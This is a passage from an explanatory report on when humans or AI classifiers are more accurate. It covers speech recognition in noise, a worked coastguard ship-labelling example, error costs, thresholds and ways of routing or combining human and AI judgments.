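Follow-ups have found conditions in which people still seem to have an advantage. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) used a measure from hearing clinics, the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener gets half the words right. On unpredictable American English sentences in noise, the largest Whisper model performed like a person with mild hearing loss. Its result was 4.9 dB worse in German. In rooms with echoes, it needed a ratio at least 5.9 dB higher than listeners did, which means speech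 almost four times as powerful relative to the noise. The researchers nevertheless estimate that the same model could beat listeners with normal hearing on American English without echoes.

Arabic is also hard for these programs because it makes up only a small part of their training data. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Aldholmi (2026) played 40 Arabic sentences, half of them commands and half questions, over the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. The listeners were 20 sighted people with normal hearing, 10 blind people and 10 people with hearing loss, who removed their hearing aids. All could replay a sentence as often as they liked. At −10 dB, Aldholmi reports word accuracies of 85% for blind listeners, 60% for sighted listeners, 55% for Whisper and 25% for listeners with hearing loss. Over the whole test, Whisper and the sighted listeners did not differ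 by a statistically significant amount.

Those overall figures look wrong, however. At −10 dB, the paper lists Whisper's error rate as 25% on commands and 20% on questions, but 45% overall, which is the sum of the two. The overall rate should lie between them, at about 22.5%. The sighted listeners' rates of 32% and 18% average 25%, not the reported 40%. By the separate figures, Whisper did better than sighted listeners on commands and slightly worse on questions, so the study doesn't show which was better in heavy noise. The result also depends heavily on who the listeners are. Averaging the two rates in the same way gives 7.5% for blind listeners and 37.5% for those with hearing loss.

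Testers can also create a large human lead through their choice of recordings. *Moravec's Paradox* (Noever and McKee, 2025) used puzzles modelled on audio CAPTCHAs, the garbled recordings that websites use to keep programs out. The best program, a version of GPT-4o, solved 9 of 131 (6.9%), while nine listeners averaged 52% (95% interval 40% to 64%). The human figure is uncertain because the listeners tried only 23 puzzles and the paper elsewhere describes their performance as nearly perfect. The result is better evidence of how programs and people compare on puzzles meant to defeat programs than of how they compare in ordinary noise.

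### The same recordings, different programs

Comparing a study from 2017 with one from 2025 can't show exactly why the winner changed, because the people, tasks and distortions changed too. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) avoids this problem by testing old and new speech-recognition programs on the same recordings as 20 listeners. The listeners could pause and replay the 30 recordings, which had signal-to-noise ratios from −2.5 to 10 dB. The researchers also ran the noisy recordings through five noise-removal programs. The last two columns below show word accuracy after the noise-removal programs that gave listeners their highest and lowest scores.

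| Listener or program | Clean | Noisy | Noise removed (best for people) | Noise removed (worst for people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 71.2% | 59.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 83.0% | 64.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |

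On clean recordings, all five programs score within 3.5 points of one another, but in noise their scores span 37 points. People do far better than QuartzNet in noise, tie with Whisper Base, and do clearly worse than Parakeet, so a test of only one program could give any of these results. The paper says that Parakeet and Whisper beat people in every setting, but its scores support this only for Parakeet and the larger Whisper models. It gives no confidence intervals for these scores.

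Noise removal made people and the newer programs less accurate, but it helped two older programs, QuartzNet and, in most cases, wav2vec 2.0. De Oliveira and colleagues think it hurt the newer programs because they were trained on a lot of noisy speech but not on speech with the odd sounds that noise removal leaves behind.

The researchers' scoring method also affects the results. Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating itself, and because added words count as errors, its word accuracy on one recording was −2,061%. The researchers counted every negative score as zero, which keeps a few extreme failures from dominating the average but also makes them hard to see.

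Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of training data, because the programs differ in other ways. Parakeet trained on about 120,000 hours of speech, but it also has a different design from QuartzNet and 600 million adjustable parameters to QuartzNet's 19 million. The clearest evidence that training itself matters comes from experiments that trained a network further on the distortion, as Dodge and Karam did with blur and noise, and Li and colleagues did with vertical lines. Those networks kept the same design, and their accuracy rose, in one case by more than 70 points.

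This limits how long any such result stays useful. If the coastguard's supplier updates the classifier with a few thousand foggy photographs, the old figure of 62% in fog was measured on a version no longer in use, and the crossover between rain and fog may have moved or disappeared. An update can also make the classifier worse in some conditions. The coastguard can test each new version without retesting its observers if it has kept their answers and the test images, and has kept those images out of the supplier's training data.

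## Should the more accurate one make the decision in each condition?

Suppose the coastguard has retested the latest version of its classifier and got the same scores as in the original ship test. The obvious routing rule is to have the AI label ships in clear weather, at dusk and in rain, and have people label them in fog. How much this helps depends on how often each condition occurs.

| Condition mix | AI alone | Observers alone | Routing |
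|---|---|---|---|
| 60% clear, 15% dusk, 15% rain, 10% fog | 89.0% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| 20% clear, 20% dusk, 20% rain, 40% fog | 78.2% | 80.2% | 83.0% |

Whether the AI or the human is better overall again depends on the mix of conditions, but the rule for who decides in each condition is the same for both mixes. The coastguard can therefore choose who should label ships in fog without knowing how often fog comes. It needs to know that only to decide whether running two systems is worth the trouble.

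The rule beats the AI alone by 12 points multiplied by the share of fog, which is 1.2 points under the first mix and 4.8 under the second. Its gain over the better of the AI and the human is largest when they are about equally good overall. At 28% fog, where they tied in the earlier calculation, the rule gains about 3.4 points.

These figures are based on the unadjusted test scores. If the true gap in fog is closer to 6.5 points, as the shrinkage calculation suggested, the gain under the first mix is only about 0.65 points.

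### When the less accurate one costs less

The rule also assumes that every error matters equally. Suppose 10 of the 100 fog images show ships of interest, and the AI and a typical observer make these errors:

| 100 fog images | AI | Typical observer |
|---|---|---|
| Ships of interest found | 9 | 5 |
| Ships of interest missed | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 37 | 21 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% |
| Cost, if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | 47 | 71 |

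The observer is 12 points more accurate than the AI, but her errors do 50% more harm in total. The AI finds four more ships but raises 16 more false alarms, so it is the better choice whenever a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. The coastguard may not know whether a missed smuggler is as bad as 8 wasted patrols or 15, but the AI is the better choice in either case.

Weighting errors by how serious they are could even reverse the rule, so that people should label ships in clear weather and the AI should label them in fog. With a miss counted as 10 points and a false alarm as 1, the AI's 5 errors in clear weather would total 50 points if all were misses. The observers' 10 errors would total 19 points if one were a miss and nine were false alarms.

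Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by the harm their errors cause when a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. They point out that in criminal sentencing, this would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally harmful. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

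Two other measures keep the errors apart. Sensitivity is the share of ships of interest that someone finds, 90% for the AI and 50% for the observer. Specificity is the share of other ships that someone correctly ignores, 59% for the AI (53 of 90) and 77% for the observer (69 of 90). Accuracy is an average of the two, and *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) gives the formula:

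accuracy = (share of interest × sensitivity) + (share not of interest × specificity)

Accuracy therefore changes with the share of ships that are of interest, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If half the ships in fog were of interest, the AI's accuracy would be 74% and the observer's 63%. Testers often include far more of the rare class than occurs in real life, because otherwise they would need thousands of images to measure sensitivity. As a result, whichever is more accurate in such a test may be less accurate in real use.

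The share of ships that are of interest also affects costs. If only 1% of ships in fog are of interest, the AI misses one and raises about 407 false alarms per 1,000 ships, at a cost of 417. The observer misses five and raises about 231, at a cost of 281. Her cost is now lower than the AI's, but ignoring every ship would have a cost of only 100.

*Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares a medical prediction model with two such defaults, treating everyone and treating no one. It measures each option by its net benefit. This is the share of all cases that are correctly flagged, minus the share that are false alarms multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a correct flag. In the original fog test, the AI's net benefit is 0.09 − 0.37/10 = 0.053 and the observer's is 0.029. The difference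 of 0.024 is equivalent to finding 2.4 more ships of interest per 100 images with no extra false alarms.

### Moving the threshold

The AI's 37 false alarms may be due more to its settings than to its ability. As in face matching, the number of false alarms depends on the threshold score above which the classifier flags a ship.

Suppose the coastguard raises the AI's threshold until it gives 21 false alarms, as many as the observer, and it still catches seven ships. Its accuracy is now 76%, two points above hers, so its 12-point deficit came entirely from the threshold. If it caught only three ships at that setting, the observer would be better at that number of false alarms. To compare the two fairly, the coastguard can hold one kind of error equal and compare the other. It can also adjust both the AI and the observer to reflect how serious each kind of error is in practice, then compare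 their total errors, weighted by seriousness.

If the score is a probability, the costs determine the best threshold. When a ship has probability *p* of being of interest, the expected cost is 10*p* for ignoring it and 1 − *p* for flagging it. Flagging has the lower expected cost when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. In the example, the higher threshold makes the AI more accurate but raises its cost from 47 to 51, so the coastguard should keep the lower threshold.

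This works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the ships given a 9% probability are of interest. A classifier that is calibrated in clear weather may be overconfident in fog. The coastguard should check calibration separately in each condition, and may need a different threshold for each.

People have thresholds as well, but these can't be observed directly. The observers should know before the test how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they also rate how sure they are of each label, the tester can work out how many ships the observers would have found with a stricter or looser threshold.

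Averaging the results of observers with different thresholds makes them look worse than they are. Suppose two equally skilled observers could each find seven ships if they accepted 21 false alarms. One is cautious and finds three with 5 false alarms, while the other is quick to flag and finds eight with 37. Their average is 5.5 ships with 21 false alarms.

### Recognising fog in time

Applying the rule requires detecting fog first. Suppose a sensor detects 70% of fog and mistakes 5% of clear cases for fog. Under the first mix, people then label the 7% of all ships that are in correctly detected fog, which gains 7% × 12 = 0.84 points. They also label the 3% of all ships that are in clear weather mistaken for fog, where the AI is more accurate, which loses 3% × 5 = 0.15 points. The net gain is about 0.7 points instead of 1.2.

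Under the foggier mix, the gain over using observers alone falls from 2.8 points to 1.3, nearly all because of missed fog.

Weather classifiers make errors of this size or larger. *A system of vision sensor based deep neural networks* (2021) tested one that recognised 85% of foggy driving scenes but only 51% of clear ones. The study's other results imply that the classifier called at most about 40 of the 300 clear images foggy. Most of its mistakes on clear images were therefore confusions with another class, which don't affect a rule that treats all weather except fog alike.

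*FujiView* (2026) describes a newer classifier for judging scenic visibility from webcams. It recognised 96% of views labelled "obscured" but only 70–72% of those labelled "clear" or "cloudy", a boundary that the paper calls subjective. Extreme conditions are easier to recognise than intermediate ones. This is somewhat reassuring for the coastguard, because misjudging the conditions matters in thick fog but hardly matters in thin mist near the crossover, where the AI and the observers are about equally accurate.

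Engineers of automated vehicles, who have worked on the same problem, call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains that a boundary defined by weather or position doesn't always match the boundary that matters for the images. For example, a visibility meter on the pier might measure clear air while a fog bank hides a ship four kilometres out.

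Conditions can also hover around the boundary. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that a vehicle near the edge of its domain could cross it many times without anyone noticing, for example if the limit is 90% humidity and the actual humidity is close to that. A simple remedy is to use two limits. The coastguard could hand decisions to people when visibility drops below 2 km and return them to the AI only when visibility rises above 3 km.

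A system must act on the condition as well as recognise it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says that the developer of a vehicle not designed for heavy snow has to show that the vehicle classifies snowfall correctly, concludes that it has left its domain, and then acts on that conclusion. The paper also suggests tracking how often the vehicle fails to detect snowfall once it is in service.

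A US investigation into Tesla cars shows what can happen when software doesn't warn the driver in time to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras, and the driver must stay attentive and intervene if needed. Separate software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis was that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine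 crashes* (2026).

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for much of the data a routing rule needs. It requests the distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. According to the letter, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that visibility was impairing the system or that they were responsible for stepping in. The investigation has no comparison with people driving without the system in the same glare or dust, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better.

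### Deciding before the evidence is conclusive

In rain, the AI is one point more accurate than the human, but the interval runs from −7 to 9, so either could be the more accurate one. One of them still has to label the ships before a more precise estimate is available.

One policy is to keep the current arrangement until a test shows a significant improvement. If observers do the job now, the AI takes over only at dusk, because its leads in clear weather and rain aren't significant. Under the first mix, the expected accuracy is then about 87%. If the AI does the job now, people take over only in fog, and the expected accuracy is 90.2%. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the 3-point difference comes entirely from who had the job first.

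In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), the economist Charles Manski criticises this habit in medicine. He objects that significance tests usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment but a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, regardless of how much harm each mistake does. He prefers to judge a decision rule by its regret, the probability of choosing the worse option multiplied by the loss from choosing it. In common settings, choosing the option with the higher average comes close to minimising the largest possible regret.

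One of Manski's examples is an early trial of a pair of drugs for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died, compared with 25 of the 100 who didn't. The researchers reported no benefit because the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Manski thinks a doctor could reasonably have taken the result as suggestive evidence for the drugs. The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that they didn't reduce deaths. Manski's rule is meant to do well on average over many decisions, so this one case doesn't refute it, but it shows that the option with the better average in a trial can easily be the wrong choice.

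Sometimes there are also good reasons to favour the current arrangement. Manski accepts that the burden of proof might fall on a new treatment when the standard one is known to work well. Another reason is that some mistakes are hard to reverse. A coastguard can change a routing rule overnight, so it can act on weak evidence. But if it dismisses its observers and later finds that it needs them, training new ones may take years.

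The coastguard can also pay for more testing, whose value depends on the stakes. The next table assumes that the coastguard starts out treating every size of lead as equally likely. The last column shows how many more ships it would label correctly if it knew for certain who was better, which analysts call the expected value of perfect information.

| Condition | Higher scorer | Probability that it is truly better | Extra correct labels per 10,000 ships in that condition |
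|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | AI | 96% | 4 |
| Dusk | AI | 98% | 2 |
| Rain | AI | 60% | 118 |
| Fog | Observers | 99% | 2 |

In rain there is a 40% chance that the observers are really better, and if they are, they are better by about 2.9 points on average. Multiplying the two gives 1.2 points, or about 118 ships in 10,000, so more rain images would be far more useful than more fog images. But a station that sees 200 ships a year in rain would gain two or three correct labels at most, which hardly justifies another round of tests. A national service that sees 50,000 could gain nearly 600.

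In Sadatsafavi and colleagues' analysis of data on 500 heart-attack patients, a model for deciding whom to treat more aggressively had a slightly higher net benefit than treating everyone, and a 75.9% probability of being the best option. The value of perfect information was only 0.0005 per decision, but across the more than 800,000 heart attacks a year in the United States, that equals about 400 patients who would die within a month and whom the better option would have identified for treatment.

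No real test gives perfect information, so this value is the most that testing could be worth. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to calculate the expected gain from a further study of a particular size. The count of decisions also needs an end point. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress* counted 988 users a year for five years. The coastguard should count only the ships it will see before the supplier's next update, because the results may not apply after that.

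Choosing a sample size to support a good decision can also require less data than choosing one to reach statistical significance. Manski describes a melanoma trial of 1,939 patients. Its designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which is an expected loss of 0.17 × 5 = 0.85 points. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that a trial of 488 patients would have kept the expected loss that low.

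### What a person's time costs

A label from an observer takes up her time, while one more label from the AI costs almost nothing. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the general rule, that consulting an expert pays when the expected loss it prevents is larger than the fee. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a version for a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the task herself. If a correct answer is worth 1, a mistake costs β and her effort costs λ, she should accept the AI's answer whenever its probability of being right is at least

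*a* − λ/(1 + β)

where *a* is her own accuracy. Applied to whole conditions, this means that people should label the ships only where their lead is greater than λ/(1 + β). If errors are equally costly and a wrong label leaves the coastguard £200 worse off than a right one, the observers' 12-point lead in fog is worth £24 a ship. If an observer's label costs more than that, the AI should label the ships in fog too, even though it is less accurate.

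The cost per ship may be higher than it looks. Fog can come at any time, so someone has to be available all year even though she labels ships for only a tenth of it. Unless she has other work in good weather, each label costs about ten times as much as it would if she labelled every ship.

Routing by weather also sends people their work all at once. If 40 ships an hour arrive in fog and an observer needs two minutes for each, she can label 30. After six hours, 60 ships are waiting and the last will wait two hours, by which time it may have landed its cargo. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this kind of congestion when a language model can pass questions to a human expert with limited capacity. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a system for routing possible glaucoma cases, accounts for several of these problems. It counts a missed case as worse than a false alarm, adds a charge for each human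 expert and limits the share of cases that go to people. The coastguard could similarly let the AI label any ships the observers can't reach in time.

### Who should be in charge

At dusk the AI is 8 points more accurate than the observers, but the coastguard might still want a person to make the final decision.

Bansal and colleagues note that legal requirements may rule out full automation of some decisions. Even where the law allows it, having an officer decide lets the captain of a ship the coastguard has boarded ask for her reasons and complain about her if they are bad. An officer may also have information the classifier lacks, such as a radio call from the ship ten minutes earlier. And observers who label ships only in fog will get less practice than those who took the test, so their accuracy may fall below 74%.

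The case against leaving the decision to the officer when the AI is more accurate is that her extra errors harm people. If she ignores the AI and decides as the observers did in the test, she makes eight more errors per 100 ships at dusk than the AI would, and holding her accountable may not help the captains she wrongly boards. (Her error rate if she sees the AI's label first is a separate question.) People can also be held responsible when they have little real control. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that in October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, which investigators hadn't confirmed. The police said that such technology doesn't relieve drivers of responsibility, but people become less vigilant when a car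 handles routine driving well.

People may also be poor judges of when to hand a decision to an AI. In 2018, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had people recruited online classify 100 images for *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. Working alone, the people averaged 71.7% and the AI, an image classifier of the time, scored 77.0%. When people could choose which images to pass to the AI, they averaged 74.0%, still below the AI alone. When the AI passed people the images it was least sure of, the pair averaged 87.0%. People handed over the difficult images more or less at random. In a second experiment, the researchers taught people a good strategy for handing over images. People followed it, but their accuracy hardly improved because they couldn't tell which of their own answers were wrong.

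This is a reason not to let each observer decide for herself when to take over from the AI, but someone can still be in charge. A named officer could answer for the rule instead of for each label. That would include how much weight the coastguard gives to a missed smuggler, the visibility at which people take over, and checking how often the fog sensor fails.

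## What do averages for a condition hide about single cases?

Under the rule "people decide in fog", an observer labels every foggy ship, including those she gets wrong and the AI would have got right. Her average accuracy of 74% and the AI's 62% don't determine how many such ships there are. Every column of this table fits both averages.

| 100 fog images | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
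|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 45.9 | 36 |
| Only the observer right | 12 | 28.1 | 38 |
| Only the AI right | 0 | 16.1 | 26 |
| Both wrong | 26 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Oracle accuracy | 74% | 90.1% | 100% |

A perfect router gets the observer's 74 images right, plus those that only the AI gets right. This total also equals the AI's 62 plus the images that only the observer gets right. The router's gain over the better of the two is therefore always the share of images that only the other one gets right, which is the smaller of the two shares that only one gets right.

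If errors are independent in all four kinds of weather, an oracle that routed every case perfectly would score about 96% on the whole ship test. The AI alone scores 82.25% and routing by weather scores 85.25%, so the weather rule gains three of the roughly 14 points that perfect routing would add.

The AI and the observers labelled the same images, so the coastguard can fill in the real table from data it already has, by making one table per observer and averaging them. The resulting shares will be rough estimates. If the AI is right and the observer wrong on 16 of 100 images, the Wilson interval for that share is 10% to 24%.

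### Do people and AI fail on the same images?

Researchers measure the overlap with a statistic called error consistency, or Cohen's kappa. Here "agreement" means the share of images that both get right or both get wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If their errors were independent, the AI and the observer would both be right or both be wrong on 55.8% of the fog images, and κ would be 0. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. In fog, κ can't exceed 0.73, because the observer gets 12 more images right than the AI, so their results must differ on at least 12 images.

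*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people's errors with those of sixteen image classifiers on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that gave one object the texture of another. On the line drawings and altered textures, the overlap between people's errors and the classifiers' was close to what chance would produce. The classifiers shared errors with one another even more than people did, so a second such classifier would be a poor backup for the first.

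Li and colleagues tested newer classifiers on the distorted pictures in LAION-C and found values of κ between 0.15 and 0.45. With the ship test's accuracies, κ values in that range would give an oracle accuracy in fog between 80% and 87%.

Most earlier studies reported κ without a confidence interval. Klein, Meyen and colleagues calculated these intervals in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) and found them about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. People's errors still resembled other people's more than they resembled a classifier's, but many reported differences between classifiers could have been due to chance. The paper recommends testing each classifier on at least 1,000 images, hard enough to keep accuracy around 75%. The coastguard's 100 fog images would give only a rough idea of κ.

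### How much of the gain can routing reach?

The most direct evidence comes from language models, not image classifiers. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, most of them like those that come up when people oversee AI systems. Some asked whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, others whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people voted on each question. These are the results for people working alone and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic:

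| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% |
| Only the AI right | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

The people scored 62.5%, the AI 65.3%, and the oracle, which routes every case perfectly, 78.0%. The oracle would have scored about 87% if errors had been independent, so people and the AI shared many mistakes. Perfect routing would still have gained 12.7 points over the AI alone, but the gain may be smaller in ordinary work because the researchers chose tasks on which both made many mistakes.

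The less accurate partner was sometimes more useful. On the test questions, pairing Sonnet with people gave an oracle accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for pairing it with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, even though the people were slightly less accurate than Gemini.

Shi and colleagues then tried real routing rules, most of which used the confidence of the AI, the people or both. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of people and AI. But with all the test questions pooled, routing between Sonnet and people working alone raised accuracy from 67.0% to about 68%, still far below the oracle's 79.1%.

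Sonnet was often consistent when it was wrong. The researchers asked it each question five times and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong verdict all five times, so the confidence-based rule kept its answer.

Another of their tests resembles routing by weather. A language model read each question and sent it to people or to the AI, following written rules about which kinds of question people had done better on in an earlier study. This router averaged about 1 point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance, and 15 points below the oracle. It did better than the AI at detecting deception but worse on questions about culture. The rules from the earlier study didn't carry over to the new set of tasks.

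Showing people the AI's suggestions may also reduce how much routing could gain. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time when working alone, but only 20.6% with three candidate answers from Sonnet. With another method, where Gemini split the task into steps and filled in the ones it was confident about, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with help did better on the questions that the AI got right. But at 20.6%, people would correct only about 7% of Sonnet's answers instead of 12.7%, and the oracle accuracy would fall to about 72%.

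The researchers warn that this comparison doesn't show cause and effect. They ran the versions with and without help as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Confidence as a finer signal than the weather

Many classifiers give each label a confidence score, which estimates the probability that the label is right. Suppose the ship classifier's confidence is 90% on 30 of the fog images and 50% on the other 70.

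| Fog images | AI right | Observer right |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with high AI confidence | 27 | 24 |
| 70 with low AI confidence | 35 | 50 |
| All 100 | 62 | 74 |

If the AI labels the 30 images and the observer labels the rest, they get 77 right. That is three more than if she labelled them all, and she has 30 fewer to do.

The AI's scores in this example are calibrated, since it is right on 90% of the images where its confidence is 90% and on half of those where it is 50%. An AI that was right on 62% of fog images and gave every one a confidence of 62% would also be calibrated, but its scores would be useless for deciding which of those images to route to it. Routing requires discrimination, meaning that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

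Poor calibration is easier to work around. If the AI's scores were 99% and 75% instead of 90% and 50%, the coastguard could still use its test results to set a threshold between them. It would go wrong only if it took the scores at face value. Both scores are higher than the observer's accuracy, which is 80% on the high-confidence images and 71% on the others, so the coastguard would then leave every image to the AI and get 62 right.

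A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5. The ship example gives 0.68. Shi and colleagues measured the same value for Gemini's stated confidence and 0.73 for Sonnet's. Rescaling the scores improved calibration but didn't necessarily improve discrimination.

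After the rescaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell to between 4 and 9 points across all the questions, but it stayed at 14 to 18 within single datasets. This is another reason for the coastguard to check calibration separately in each kind of weather.

Low AI confidence doesn't mean that people will do better, because an image that is hard for the AI may also be hard for people. When Sonnet's five answers to a question about culture disagreed with each other and only one side was right, the people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. In the same situation on reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right 17 times and the people 11 times.

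A router therefore needs to estimate the person's chance of being right as well as the AI's. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal rule, which is to hand a case to the person whenever they are more likely than the AI to be right. The paper also shows that even the best router falls short of this ideal when the person has information the router can't observe. For example, if an observer has heard a ship's radio call and the router has no record of it, the router can use only the observer's average accuracy on ships that look like this one.

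Confidence routing can still work well, as it did in the experiment by Fügener and colleagues, where the AI passed people the images for which its confidence was lowest.

### Combining both answers

Routing uses only one answer per ship. Combining the two answers can exceed the oracle accuracy, because two people or programs that would each be wrong alone can be right together.

Suppose 1% of ships are of interest and the coastguard flags any ship with a probability above 9%, the threshold from the earlier cost calculation. The AI detects an unusual hull, and the observer notices that the ship's lights are off. Either sign alone multiplies the odds by five, which raises the probability to 4.8%, too low to flag the ship. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by 25, which raises the probability to 20%, so the coastguard should flag the ship.

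In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with a rare disease. They measure an AI's value to a person by how much its evidence could improve on the best decision that person could make without it. This can be more or less than the AI's value on its own. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a task with four classes and two clues, in which the person sees one clue and the AI sees the other. Even perfect routing between them can't get every case right, because some cases need both clues.

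Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much combining should help. In their model, the person and the AI each have a score for every possible label. The score is higher on average for the right label but also contains random noise, and the person's noise may be correlated with the AI's. The model gets the AI's scores directly and infers the person's from her label and her confidence rating (low, medium or high). It then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. If *h* and *m* are the abilities of the human and the machine relative to the noise, and ρ is the correlation, the pair's ability *c* is given by

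c² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

With no correlation, even a much weaker partner helps. With correlation, a partner whose ability is exactly ρ times the other's adds nothing.

Among 145 people and five neural networks that classified noisy pictures, the estimated ρ was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. The next table applies the formula to the ship test with a ρ of 0.4.

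| Condition | Routing by weather | Combining both |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 95% | 96.2% |
| Dusk | 88% | 89.3% |
| Rain | 84% | 87.8% |
| Fog | 74% | 74.1% |
| All 400 images | 85.25% | 86.9% |

Combining the AI's and observer's scores helps most in rain, where the two are almost equally accurate and routing by weather gains nothing. It hardly helps in fog, because the AI's ability there is about 0.47 times the observer's, close to the point where the AI's score adds nothing. These figures are optimistic because they assume the coastguard has an exact score from the observer as well as from the AI.

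In the experiment, pairs of one person and one network were more accurate when the model had both confidence scores and an estimate of which classes each tended to confuse, rather than only their labels. Accuracy rose from 89.5% to 93.3% with the mildest noise and from 63.6% to 74.8% with the strongest. Steyvers and colleagues counted a mixed pair as a success if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a different test from beating the better partner working alone. Mixed pairs passed only when the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy.

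In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) replaced this model with a logistic regression that runs in seconds instead of days. On the noisiest pictures, where most networks did better than people, adding a person to one or two networks always improved accuracy. Weighting the answers by confidence made no difference to these mixed teams, but it did help on another task, in which people and language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies.

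A rule that combines human and AI answers can also consider who gave which answer. On one group of robot tasks in the study by Shi and colleagues, people said "refuse" and Sonnet said "go ahead" 63 times, and the people were right in 48 of those cases. The opposite disagreement happened only three times. Following the people whenever they refuse would have worked well, but a router that chooses between people and AI before either has answered can't apply that rule. The researchers found this pattern by looking through their results, so it needs checking on new tasks.

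### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the AI gives a ship an 80% probability of being "of interest" because of a blurred shape on its deck, and an observer who is right 74% of the time also labels it "of interest". If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 92%. But if she is reacting to the same blurred shape and would agree with the AI about any such image, the probability should stay at 80%.

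This helps explain a surprising result from Nalisnick and colleagues. Using the noisy pictures from the study by Steyvers and colleagues, they varied how well calibrated a classifier was, then combined its output with people's answers using a rule that assumes independent errors. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. They repeated the test on photographs of skin lesions, with a simulated person who saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position. There, the best-calibrated version did give the best combination, because the classifier and the simulated person had different evidence.

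A coastguard that combines human and classifier answers should therefore estimate the correlation from images both have labelled, as the model with ρ does, rather than assume it is zero. It should also judge each version of the classifier by the accuracy of the combined answers.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data it needs | When it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by condition | Accuracy of people and AI in each condition, even from separate tests | One of them is far ahead in some conditions |
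| Routing by confidence | The AI's confidence, and answers from both on the same test images | The AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and people do better where it is low |
| Combining both answers | Answers from both, ideally with confidence, on the same test images and on every real case | They are about equally accurate and have different evidence |

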